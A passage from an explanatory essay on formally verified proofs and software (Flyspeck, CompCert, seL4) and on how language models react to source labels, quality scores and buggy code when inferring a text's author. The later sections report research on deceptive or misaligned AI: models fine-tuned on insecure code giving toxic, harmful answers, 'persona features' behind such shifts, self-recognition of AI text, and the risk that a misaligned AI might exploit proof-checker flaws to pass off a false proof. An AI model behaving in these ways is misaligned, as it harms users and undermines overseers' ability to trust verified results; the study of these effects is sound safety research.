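The wording of the request therefore matters a lot. "No errors found in five years of use" describes what people observed, and it can be true of human-written code that still has faults. A predictor can satisfy that condition without inferring an AI author, but the user may get a program with undiscovered errors. "Contains no errors" rules out such programs, and at ordinary error rates it makes an AI the more likely author after a few thousand lines.

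## Machine-checked work: the Kepler proof and verified system software

Some of the Shuttle's most dangerous errors appeared only when rare events coincided, in combinations no inspector had thought to check. A mathematical proof can cover every combination at once. People also make mistakes in proofs, so some mathematicians and programmers write theirs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

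### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof starts from a specification, which for a theorem is its exact statement. The proof derives that statement from axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the proof kernel accepts each step only if a fixed rule of logic allows it. The kernel is part of a proof assistant, a larger program that helps people write the steps. Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants.

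Here is a complete example in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first line is the specification, which states that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b) for all natural numbers a and b. This means that the sum of two even numbers is even. The second line is the proof, which cites a theorem from Lean's library, that 2(a + b) equals 2a + 2b, and reverses it. If the first line ended with `a * b` instead of `a + b`, the proof would not fit the statement and Lean would reject it.

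The name `sum_of_evens` plays no part in the check. The theorem would still have passed under the name `fermats_last_theorem`. The symbols can also mislead a reader. Natural numbers are never negative, so when Lean subtracts a natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this convention may prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

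However long a proof is, its correctness depends only on the kernel, the specification and the definitions behind it. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams et al., 2015) describes the kernel of HOL Light, which has ten rules of inference, three axioms and just a few hundred lines of code. Only the kernel can turn steps suggested by the rest of the program into a theorem. Other researchers have studied this code closely and produced a formal proof that it is correct.

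### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs, which fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

The argument has four main steps:

1. Divide space into cells in a way that reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbours.
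2. Describe the arrangement of the neighbours as a graph, a network of points and lines.
3. Have a computer list every graph that could come from a counterexample.
4. Show, again by computer, that no real arrangement of balls fits any graph on the list.

The last step simplifies the conditions a counterexample would have to meet. For example, suppose a counterexample would need a number $x$ with $x + x^2 \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$. If we replace $x^2$ with a new variable $y$, which must be at least 4, then $x + y$ is at least 6 and can't also be at most 3, so there is no such counterexample. The version of the proof that a computer eventually checked had 18,762 graphs, 43,078 sets of linear conditions like these, and nearly a thousand harder inequalities that had to hold over whole ranges of values.

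The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review lasted for years, until the exhausted referees quit. They had checked many claims and found them essentially correct, and they were strongly convinced that the approach worked. But they could not certify the whole proof, and it did not appear in full until 2006. The journal's editors also announced that they might not have the computer part of such proofs checked line by line.

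Hales had hoped for a quick decision, partly because the conjecture had a history of false claims. Another mathematician had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to it after a heated debate. Frustrated by the delay, he announced in January 2003 that he would bypass the referees and produce a formal proof, in a project he called Flyspeck.

### What Flyspeck proved

The formal statement of the conjecture is short. A packing is a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, in which any two different points are at least 2 apart. Let $N(r)$ be the number of these points inside a sphere of radius $r$. The theorem is that for every packing there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $r \ge 1$,

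$$N(r) \le \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

Multiplying both sides by the volume of one ball, $4\pi/3$, and dividing by the volume of the sphere, $4\pi r^3/3$, shows that this is Kepler's claim. The left side becomes the share of the sphere that the balls fill, apart from balls that stick out at the edge. The right side becomes $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$, and $c/r$ approaches zero as the sphere grows.

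The team chose this form, which doesn't mention volume, to keep the statement simple. They proved in a separate theorem that the terms in the statement, such as $\pi$, square roots and distance, have their usual properties. A mathematician can check whether the team formalised the right claim by reading roughly one page.

The proof is about half a million lines long. Hales estimates it took 20 work-years, and the official account has 22 authors from several countries. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. Checking the nearly one thousand inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours in summer 2014, because HOL Light did even basic arithmetic as logical deduction. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

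Formalisation exposed a serious error in the original proof of the "main estimate", the hardest part of the text. Twelve referees had spent years on the proof without finding it. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* calls it the most significant error that the project found, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) corrects it. The theorem itself was true. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors in the text, which runs to about 300 pages. That suggests about one error a page, though some of these may have come from drafts that the referees never saw.

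The team also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. It had not affected the 1998 results, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs.

*Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) describes a similar case, in which Sébastien Gouëzel tried to formalise a published geometry result by Vladimir Shchur and found an error that took some work to repair.

Hales, who describes himself as a "revisionist", formalised a revised version of the 1998 proof, in which he replaced the way of dividing space, the inequalities and much of the terminology. Hales and colleagues therefore state that they can't claim the original proof is free of errors. Similarly, a published paper labelled "formally verified" may give a different argument for its theorem from the one the computer checked.

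The formal proof also has a gap. One group proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs was complete, while the other teams worked in HOL Light. No tool could transfer the result, so the team translated its statement by hand and assumed it in HOL Light without proof. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". People make slips in this kind of work, though it requires only faithful copying of definitions, not mathematical reasoning, and anyone can compare the two versions.

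### A compiler and six CPU-years of random tests

For software, the proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, translates source code into processor instructions. Its developers used Rocq to prove that this translation preserves the meaning of the source code. The proof covers CompCert's optimisations, which rewrite a program to make it faster and are a common source of errors in other compilers.

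In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 teams of compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

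At first, random test programs exposed errors in CompCert too. One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's translation evaluated it as false. This error and five like it were in the front end, which prepares the source code for the proved stages and was not covered by any proof. The main developer then extended the proof to some of the front end.

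Two other bugs came from the specification. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the PowerPC processor had left out this size limit, so the proof was valid only for the processor as described. In practice, the assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction.

By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues could find no more wrong translations in CompCert's development version. It was the only compiler they tested that reached this point. Random tests can't show that no errors remain, and Csmith did not generate some features of C, such as floating-point numbers. But the same method found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested and none in CompCert's.

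Later experience fits this pattern. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the problems found in CompCert were in its verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) gives two examples. CompCert printed one rarely used instruction incorrectly, and the formal description of two other instructions omitted the fact that they overwrite some of the processor's temporary storage.

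Engineers can reduce the risk of such errors by using only the proved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that uses CompCert without any of its unproved extensions. Rocq also rechecks the whole proof each time somebody builds CompCert from source.

### An operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel controls the hardware and has unlimited access to it, so one mistake in the kernel can undermine every other program on the computer. This kind of kernel is unrelated to a proof kernel. The seL4 kernel has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how they proved that the C code follows its specification.

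The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one gives the effect of each request a program can make. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. The proof shows that the second description allows everything the C code does, and that the first allows everything the second allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and never misbehaves because of a malicious request.

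Most of the work went into invariants, which are properties that must be true before and after every operation. For example, each link in a list must point to the right neighbour. The team proved over 150 invariants, and for each one had to show that no operation in the kernel could break it.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the group behind seL4, lists 7,500 lines of verified C code and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The project took about 25 person-years. Writing the kernel, including a prototype, took only 2.2 of these, and much of the rest went into tools that later projects could reuse. The group estimated that it could repeat the project in less than 10 person-years. It also compared the cost with an industry rule of thumb for certified software, but its paper gives that rule as $10,000 a line and the web page gives it as $1,000,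 so the comparison is of little use.

seL4's programmers, like the Shuttle's, made about as many mistakes as anyone else. Student projects and early testing found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. That is about 18 per thousand lines, close to the 16 per thousand listed in the Colorado slides as typical when testing begins. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, and the code checked for that value almost everywhere but checked for zero in one place. Even simple mistakes like this could often have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

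The specification had errors too. NICTA, the Australian research centre where most of the team worked, counted about 150 in the specification and another 150 in the design (NICTA slides, 2009). The team found them because a proof fails when the specification and the code disagree, but it succeeds if both contain the same mistake. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their result shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is much shorter than the code and easier to reason about. It still runs to 4,900 lines, while the Kepler conjecture fits in one formula, so a mistake in the seL4 specification would be much easier to overlook.

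The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler. The blog microkerneldude describes an automated check that the compiled program has the properties the team proved for the C code.

Changing a verified program can take a lot of work, because the proof has to cover the new code as well. One new feature altered less than 5% of the kernel but broke so many invariants that the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Teams that verify their code therefore have a strong reason to keep their programs small.

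### Where the remaining faults are

CompCert and seL4 are the best-known successes, so a fairer test would include less polished work. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that exchange messages to keep their copies of data consistent. The researchers found 16 faults by reading the code, testing it with faulty networks and disks, and checking for bugs known from unverified systems.

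| Where the faults were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server mistook part of a client's request for the whole and crashed |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't rule out carrying out one request twice |
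| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol errors in the bug reports of mature, unverified systems. They then spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors in the verified systems and found none.

The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code. If they totaled about 1,000 lines across the three systems, 16 faults would be an ordinary rate for lightly tested code. This is a rough guess, but it agrees with the evidence from seL4 that formal proof removes mistakes only from the parts it covers and doesn't make programmers more careful.

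Most of the 11 connecting faults came from assumptions about the outside world. The proof for Chapar, for example, was valid but assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once. It didn't apply to the real program, which used a network that can lose or repeat messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

Faults in the checking software are rarer but could be more serious, since they can make a false result look proven. Two of the three tool faults in the table were of this kind. Incompatible libraries triggered one, and an operating-system signal triggered the other. Both were in the framework that runs the check and reports the result, not in the program that examines the logic. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* considers it unlikely that anyone would accidentally hit a fault in the proof checker and prove something false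 without noticing.

That reassurance applies only to accidents. Hales and colleagues quote their colleague Mark Adams, who audited Flyspeck, as advising that an auditor "must assume malicious intent", because a dishonest user might exploit a flaw to finish on time. This advice matters more if the author might be a misaligned AI. One safeguard is to check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel, as Adams did for the main part of Flyspeck using HOL Zero. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each kernel.

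No kernel checks the prose around a proof, including its comments, its introduction and the explanation of what the theorem means. Hales's book *Dense Sphere Packings* explains in ordinary mathematical language what the Flyspeck scripts prove. The team linked the book to the scripts by giving each lemma a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, that appears in both. Hales recalls that keeping the book and the scripts in agreement as each changed took considerable effort. The codes show which passages correspond, but only a human reader can tell whether those passages mean the same thing.

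### What a passed check reveals about the author

The Colorado slides give a rate of two errors per thousand lines for released software. At that rate, 7,500 lines would contain 15 errors on average, and the chance of none would be about three in ten million. Even at 0.1 per thousand, the upper limit for modified Shuttle code, the chance of none would be only 47%. If the seL4 proof and its assumptions are sound, the verified code certainly follows its specification. The absence of such errors is then no evidence about the author, as with any perfect check. None of the other institutions comes close to this certainty, even for a single kind of error.

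Unlike edited books or the Shuttle's code, finished formal proofs contain almost no errors of the kind the checker detects, so a predictor has almost none to reproduce. A predictor that has learned what these proofs are like should therefore write valid steps without being asked for perfection as well. A weak predictor will still make mistakes, but a user can catch invalid steps by running the proof kernel on the output. This is a separate safeguard from predicting a careful author. The proof must also work with a particular version of its library. After Flyspeck was complete, a change to HOL Light's library forced the team to update its scripts.

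The predictor can still learn about the author from how much work the proof must have taken. Flyspeck's half a million lines took 20 work-years, or about 25,000 lines per work-year. The rate for seL4's proof was about 10,000. Lines of proof aren't strictly comparable between projects, and newer tools, including AI assistants, make people faster. But these rates are a rough guide to what a human team could do before such assistants existed. A long proof isn't necessarily the work of an AI, since people had completed one of half a million lines by 2014.

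Speed can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a prompt describes a formal proof of 100,000 lines that five people finished in a month, nearly ten times Flyspeck's rate. Suppose also that the odds before considering speed were 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human author, and that one in 100,000 human projects works this fast, compared with half of AI projects. The odds become 50 to 1 in favour of an AI, even though the proof contains no errors that could identify its author. These numbers are invented, but the dates and names in a prompt clearly affect the odds. A project of that size is more believable as human work if its records show a team making changes over several years.

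Hubinger and colleagues' objection that people can't formally specify most of what they want from a powerful AI applies here too. The Kepler conjecture is nearly an ideal case for machine checking, because one short formula captures what mathematicians wanted to know and the proof is far too long to check by hand. An operating-system kernel already needs thousands of lines of specification. Nobody knows how to formally specify what makes a research plan or a policy recommendation good. A formal proof could at most cover some calculation within the plan or recommendation.

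## Language models trained or prompted with labels of source and quality

A journal's name or a passed proof check in a prompt is useful only if it changes what the model writes. Most of the direct evidence on labels concerns web addresses, because nearly every document in a training set comes with one. Evidence on how models respond to errors comes mainly from code, where researchers can count faults by running the program.

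### Training with web addresses

Training on labelled documents goes back at least to CTRL, a language model from 2019. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes how CTRL's developers put a code, such as the website a text came from, in front of each training document. A user could then steer the model by starting a prompt with one of these codes.

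Gao and colleagues did something similar with web addresses. For the first 90% of training, they put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document, and the model learned to predict the document but not the address. They left the addresses out for the last 10%. A model trained with addresses to the end did badly on prompts without one, averaging 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7%, and the model trained without addresses in the final phase averaged 56.7%.

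All three models had 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on 160 billion tokens (short units of text). An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by 33%. The improvement was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Each result comes from a single training run, but when the team repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with different data, the average changed by only about 0.1 points.

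One explanation is that the address gives the model information about the author that it would otherwise have to infer from the text. A document about Tim Cook, the head of Apple, might be a company biography or a joke about his surname, and the address makes one of these much more likely. But Gao and colleagues got the same 56.7% after replacing every address with a random string, so documents from the same source only need to share a label for training to be faster. A label that a user invents must also contain words that are meaningful to the model, because the model hasn't seen that label before.

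The labels most relevant to checked work were probably rare in this training data. Wikipedia was the most common source, with 0.256% of the documents. The 50 most common sources include several professionally edited newspapers but no journal publisher. The training data therefore contained far more documents labeled with a newspaper's address than with any one journal's.

### When the address is false

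Gao and colleagues also put addresses in front of test questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that the model trained with addresses answered correctly, with no worked examples in the prompt. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Address in the prompt | Common-sense questions | ARC, easier | ARC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
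| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

The questions came from standard tests, not from either website, so both addresses were false. The trivia site's address still raised accuracy on common-sense questions by about six points. The model responded to what the label suggested, whether or not it was true, as one would expect if labels work as observation conditionals. A user can therefore benefit from putting a journal's name on a prompt that didn't come from a journal, although the output still hasn't been reviewed.

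In the paper's introduction, the researchers credit this six-point gain to factquizmaster.com, an address they made up. The detailed results show the gain only for factmonster.com, which is real. The researchers used factquizmaster.com on another test, where accuracy rose from 51.2% to 51.6%. Across all ten tests, addresses they devised raised the average by 0.5 points for the model trained with addresses and 0.1 for an ordinary model. On the common-sense questions, though, such an address helped both models about equally, by 1.4 and 1.3 points. The evidence that models respond to invented sources is therefore much weaker than the introduction suggests.

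It is also unclear whether the trivia site's address made a knowledgeable author more likely or indicated that a short, correct answer should follow a question. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gain, because with five worked examples and no address, the same model answered 63.8% of the common-sense questions correctly, more than it did with the address alone.

Labels had a clearer effect on tone. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts from each model, with and without en.wikipedia.org in front, and scored them with a program that detects abusive language. The Wikipedia address lowered the abuse scores of both models, more so for the model trained with addresses. This result is weak evidence of how a label would affect errors of reasoning, because a model can easily avoid abuse by changing its style but needs skill to avoid a false step in a proof.

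### Scores for quality

A developer could label documents by quality instead of relying on the reputation of their source. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared both approaches in models with 1.5 billion parameters. For the quality score, a program predicted how educational another language model would rate each page, from 0 to 5. The score doesn't count errors, so a page can explain a false claim clearly and still score well.

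In their experiments, only the full web address made training faster. A model trained with it matched an ordinary model's results with 60 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. They could not reproduce the improvement Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because they used different data and a different testing program.

Asking for high quality had a small effect. Putting "Quality Score: 5" before the test questions raised the average of the model trained on scores from 46.6% to 47.0%, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. Naming a suitable topic and format raised the average of a model trained on those labels more, from 46.7% to 47.5%. The training set contained only pages that scored 3 or higher, so the quality labels may have been too similar to teach the model much.

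A follow-up experiment in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) supports that explanation. It used scores with one decimal place instead of whole numbers. The finer scores saved about as much training data as web addresses did, while the whole numbers still had no effect. If this carries over to human checking, a model may learn less from a plain "peer-reviewed" label on millions of papers than from one that distinguishes between journals or records how many errors a later search found.

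In the same experiment, giving the model both an address and a fine-grained score had no lasting benefit. The odds formula assumes that two independent labels each contribute in full, but a real model may learn to rely mainly on one. However, these results concern the speed of training, not what a model infers from a prompt.

A user can also strengthen a label artificially. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi computed the probability of each next token $x$ with the label and without it, then sampled in proportion to

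$$p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid \text{label})}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary prediction with the label in the prompt, and a larger $\gamma$ exaggerates the label's effect. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to how likely the label is, given the text. Raising it to the power 1.5, the value they mostly used, has roughly the effect of making a label that is 100 times more likely on human work 1,000 times more likely. In the earlier example with invented error rates, that would raise the crossover length only from 256 pages to 307. The result is also no longer a faithful prediction of what anyone would write.

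### Faulty code in the prompt

A model might also infer the author's competence from the work in the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test of this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three of the earlier problems with either correct or buggy solutions.

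Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy solutions, and the difference was greater in larger versions of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The prompts with and without bugs had the same format and similar content, so the difference came from the bugs. Each new problem was separate from the earlier ones, so Codex couldn't have failed simply by copying a faulty line or building on a broken function.

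The Codex researchers thought it unlikely that the bugs had confused the model by being unusual. They had chosen mistakes that are common in public code, such as off-by-one errors, and Codex's training data contained plenty of poor code. The effect of size is also evidence against confusion, because a larger model should be harder to confuse but better at recognising the work of a poor programmer. However, the researchers did not test what Codex inferred about the programmer. Their results show that it matched the quality of the surrounding code, which it could have done without any representation of an author.

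*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a far larger effect. On one set of problems, four models completed 41.1–54.9% of half-written functions correctly when the first half was sound, and 0.5–3.1% when it contained a potential bug. With no first half at all, they did better than with a buggy one, at 3.9–9.3%. This effect is harder to interpret because a correct answer required noticing the bug and working around it. The researchers suggest that the models overlooked small changes or couldn't write the unusual code needed to compensate, and neither explanation involves a judgement about the code's author.

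The Codex researchers proposed labelling training code by quality and then prompting the model with the high-quality label. They noted that bug-free code is very hard for people to write, so developers might have to select good examples by formal analysis. A label based on formal analysis would cover specific kinds of error, unlike a score for educational value. The training examples with that label would also be free of those errors, which isn't true of most labels that human institutions provide.

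### Author names, misspellings and comments

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, responds to smaller signs of care in its prompt. The researchers asked it to complete a function that deletes an email address from a database. A careless version allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. They changed one feature of the prompt at a time and counted the vulnerable completions.

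| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable completions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names Andrey Petrov, lead author of a very popular code library, as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce, lead author of the paper, as the author | 11 of 24 |
| Misspells words in comments and names | 13 of 23 |
| Adds a comment that an SQL injection vulnerability has been fixed | 12 of 25 |
| Adds a similar function without the vulnerability | 0 of 18 |
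| Adds a similar function with the vulnerability | 17 of 18 |

The difference between 6 and 4 vulnerable completions could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two names is larger, but it is only one of many comparisons in the experiment, and there is no obvious reason why Copilot would have associated Pearce's name with poor security. He and his colleagues had expected Petrov's name to help because so many people had presumably vetted his code. Provenance labels rely on this kind of inference, but the experiment is too small to show whether Copilot makes it.

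Misspellings produced the strongest result of the superficial changes. If they made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. But the researchers tried 16 variations, so one such result would not be surprising. Misspelled words don't make a program less secure, so if the effect is real, Copilot used one kind of error to predict another by the same author.

The comment about a fixed vulnerability suggests a risk in labelling text as checked. Copilot wrote vulnerable code more often with the comment than without it. This could be chance, but there is no sign that the label helped. Such comments may be most common in programs where somebody has made these mistakes before, so a label that describes a repair can be evidence of a careless author as well as a careful reviewer.

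Nearby code had by far the largest effect, too large to plausibly be due to chance. Copilot may simply have imitated the neighbouring function, since both needed the same sort of database command. A user would do better to fill the prompt with good work than to describe the author as good.

### What fine-tuning on bad code changes

Fine-tuning can have much wider effects than a prompt. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on answers containing insecure code. The assistants then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming.

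Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the change. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material didn't have it either. This second comparison is more revealing because the code still had faults, but the circumstances gave an innocent reason for them. An assistant that gives insecure code to someone who asked for help is careless or malicious, while a teacher who shows it to a class is doing their job. The models seem to have learned from the faults and the circumstances together, as back inference would require.

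Later work supports an explanation based on character. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that researchers have since produced similar misbehaviour with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on a task. They have also found "persona features", patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to kinds of character and help cause the misbehaviour. One group found that it is easier for a model to adopt a broad character than to learn a narrow bad habit.

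In these experiments, fine-tuning on harmless material such as outdated bird names also shifted a model's apparent identity in unexpected ways. An outdated name is an error by current standards and a fairly good clue to when the author lived. A predictor might likewise treat errors in a supposedly edited text as evidence of when it was written, apart from anything they suggest about the editor.

### Signs that a model recognises AI text

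These models contain information about authorship. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues gave their models about the first hundred tokens of Guardian articles by 13 journalists, then trained small classifiers to identify the journalist from the models' internal activity. Classifiers using the later layers were right for every article held back for testing. The journalists may have written about different subjects, which would make the task easier. The test also doesn't show that the models use this information to choose the next word.

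The best-known example of a model attributing text to an AI is the GPT-3.5 article that ended with a credit to "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues took this to mean that by the end of the article the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. The example doesn't establish that, because they sampled at a temperature of zero, which selects the most likely next token at each step. "An AI writer" could have been the most likely credit with a probability far below one half, if the rest was spread over thousands of human names. They also got different text when they tried to repeat the result on a later day, so the model had apparently changed. These problems, the possible influence of fine-tuning and the different answer at the start of the article make the example little more than an illustration.

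They also asked a version of GPT-3.5 directly whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, but it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The model evidently responded to dates without checking them carefully against the text, so it is a poor guide to how a more capable predictor would treat an improbable label.

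A model's ability to recognise its own text depends on whether it judges text better than it writes it. Suppose that a model's text is, on average, 1% more likely per word under the model than under an exact model of human writing. After 700 words, the evidence that the model wrote it is $1.01^{700}$, or about 1,060 to 1. Using that evidence requires knowing both probabilities, but a predictor that has seen only human text has a single best estimate of what people write, which it uses both to write and to judge.

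Hubinger and colleagues expect that judging will often still be easier, because some claims are easier to check than to produce. In their example, a model may be unable to factor an enormous number but able to multiply the proposed factors and detect that they are wrong. If the model's own output contains a mistake that no competent human would have published, it may then have evidence that an AI wrote the text. In an extreme case, the model might infer that it is predicting itself, and almost anything it wrote would then count as a correct prediction.

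Recognising one's own text is also different from recognising AI text in general. A test could give a model pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, with the AI passage written by the same model in half of the pairs and by another model in the rest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on both kinds of pair, and only a higher score on pairs with its own text than on the others would indicate self-recognition. The human passages matter because a model that often labels text as AI-written will label much of its own writing correctly even if it can't recognise it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, tends to attribute some untouched Arabic articles to an AI.

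### Assistants trained by reinforcement learning

Pre-training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning rewards it for results, such as code that passes tests or answers that people rate highly. An assistant trained this way should be less likely to continue faulty code with more faulty code. The Codex researchers proposed training on human ratings partly to reduce this effect, and it may well be smaller in newer coding assistants than it was in Codex. After such training, a model's output is no longer a forecast of what a human programmer would have written, so a label of human origin is less useful.

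In a conversation, an assistant may treat "peer-reviewed paper" at the top of a message as a request for formal, careful writing rather than as evidence that referees saw the text. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predictor may treat an improbable observation as a prompt that someone wrote to extract a prediction. An assistant is probably even more likely to do this, because its later training consists largely of requests from users. Treating the label as a request could improve the text, but it would not make a human author more likely. Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with this later training.

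Inferences about character appear to persist better through post-training. GPT-4o was already a finished assistant when Betley and colleagues changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on insecure code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* lists further demonstrations in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers typically train by reinforcement learning. It also cites a 2026 argument that fine-tuning on only one narrow kind of data is an unrealistic model of ordinary training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. The size of these effects may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in normal use.

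All of these results come from changing the model's parameters. They make it plausible that an assistant still represents different kinds of author and can shift between them, but they don't show that naming a journal in a prompt would be enough to make it shift, or that it would shift towards a careful human author rather than a more formal version of the assistant.

### An experiment on errors and human origin together

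None of these experiments varied both the absence of errors and the evidence of a human author. Pearce and colleagues changed names and spelling in separate prompts. Betley and colleagues came closer by putting the same errors in an innocent context, but they varied the reason for the errors, not whether a human or an AI had made them.

The missing experiment would start with human texts that the model hasn't seen, such as private manuscripts from before 2020. Researchers would correct every misspelling in one copy of each text and add a known number of misspellings to another. Each copy would appear with no label, with a label that makes a human author more likely, or with a description of a checking process that any author's text would go through. They would cut the texts off at various lengths and measure the probability a base model gives to a human or an AI author in a closing credit.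 A credit line may itself suggest an AI, so every version would need the same one. The researchers would also let the model continue each text and count the errors in the continuation.

Under the odds formula, the logarithm of the odds should fall in a straight line as clean pages accumulate. A label of human authorship should raise the whole line, a label of checking should make it less steep, and each misspelling should raise the logarithm by the same amount.

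The next table shows the predicted odds for clean text. It uses the Danish newspapers' rate of 0.7 errors a page for people, assumes a tenth of that rate for AIs, and starts from odds of 1,000 to 1. The authorship label is 100 times more likely to appear on human work than on AI work, and the check removes 90% of the errors from any author's text.

| Clean pages | No label | Label of human authorship | Label of checking |
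|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 43 | 4,300 | 730 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 180 | 530 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 280 |

The authorship label works better at five pages and the checking label works better at ten, so even fairly short texts could show which kind of inference a model makes. If the odds hardly changed with length, the absence of misspellings would not be affecting the model's inference, and a user could request clean spelling without making an AI author more likely. This result is quite possible if wording is much stronger evidence than spelling, as the detector results suggest.

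Credit lines can't show whether the inferred author affects the rest of the text. To test this, researchers could train a small model on invented documents by careless humans, well-edited humans and flawless AIs, and give the AIs a harmless habit such as praising a fictional town. Because they set the error rates, they would know the correct odds exactly. They could then prompt the model with clean text, with and without an editor's label, and count how often it praised the town. Training one of Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter models took about two days on 32 processors, and this experiment could use a far smaller model.

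## AI-written material in edited, reviewed and checked work

Most of the examples so far have started from invented odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human author, but researchers have estimated how much AI writing several kinds of labelled text contain. If AIs wrote a share $s$ of the texts that carry a label, the odds that a human wrote any one of them are $(1-s)/s$, so odds of 1,000 to 1 mean about one AI text in a thousand. Those odds were a reasonable guess for papers, referees' reports and newspapers until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they are now far too high for all three.

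### Published papers

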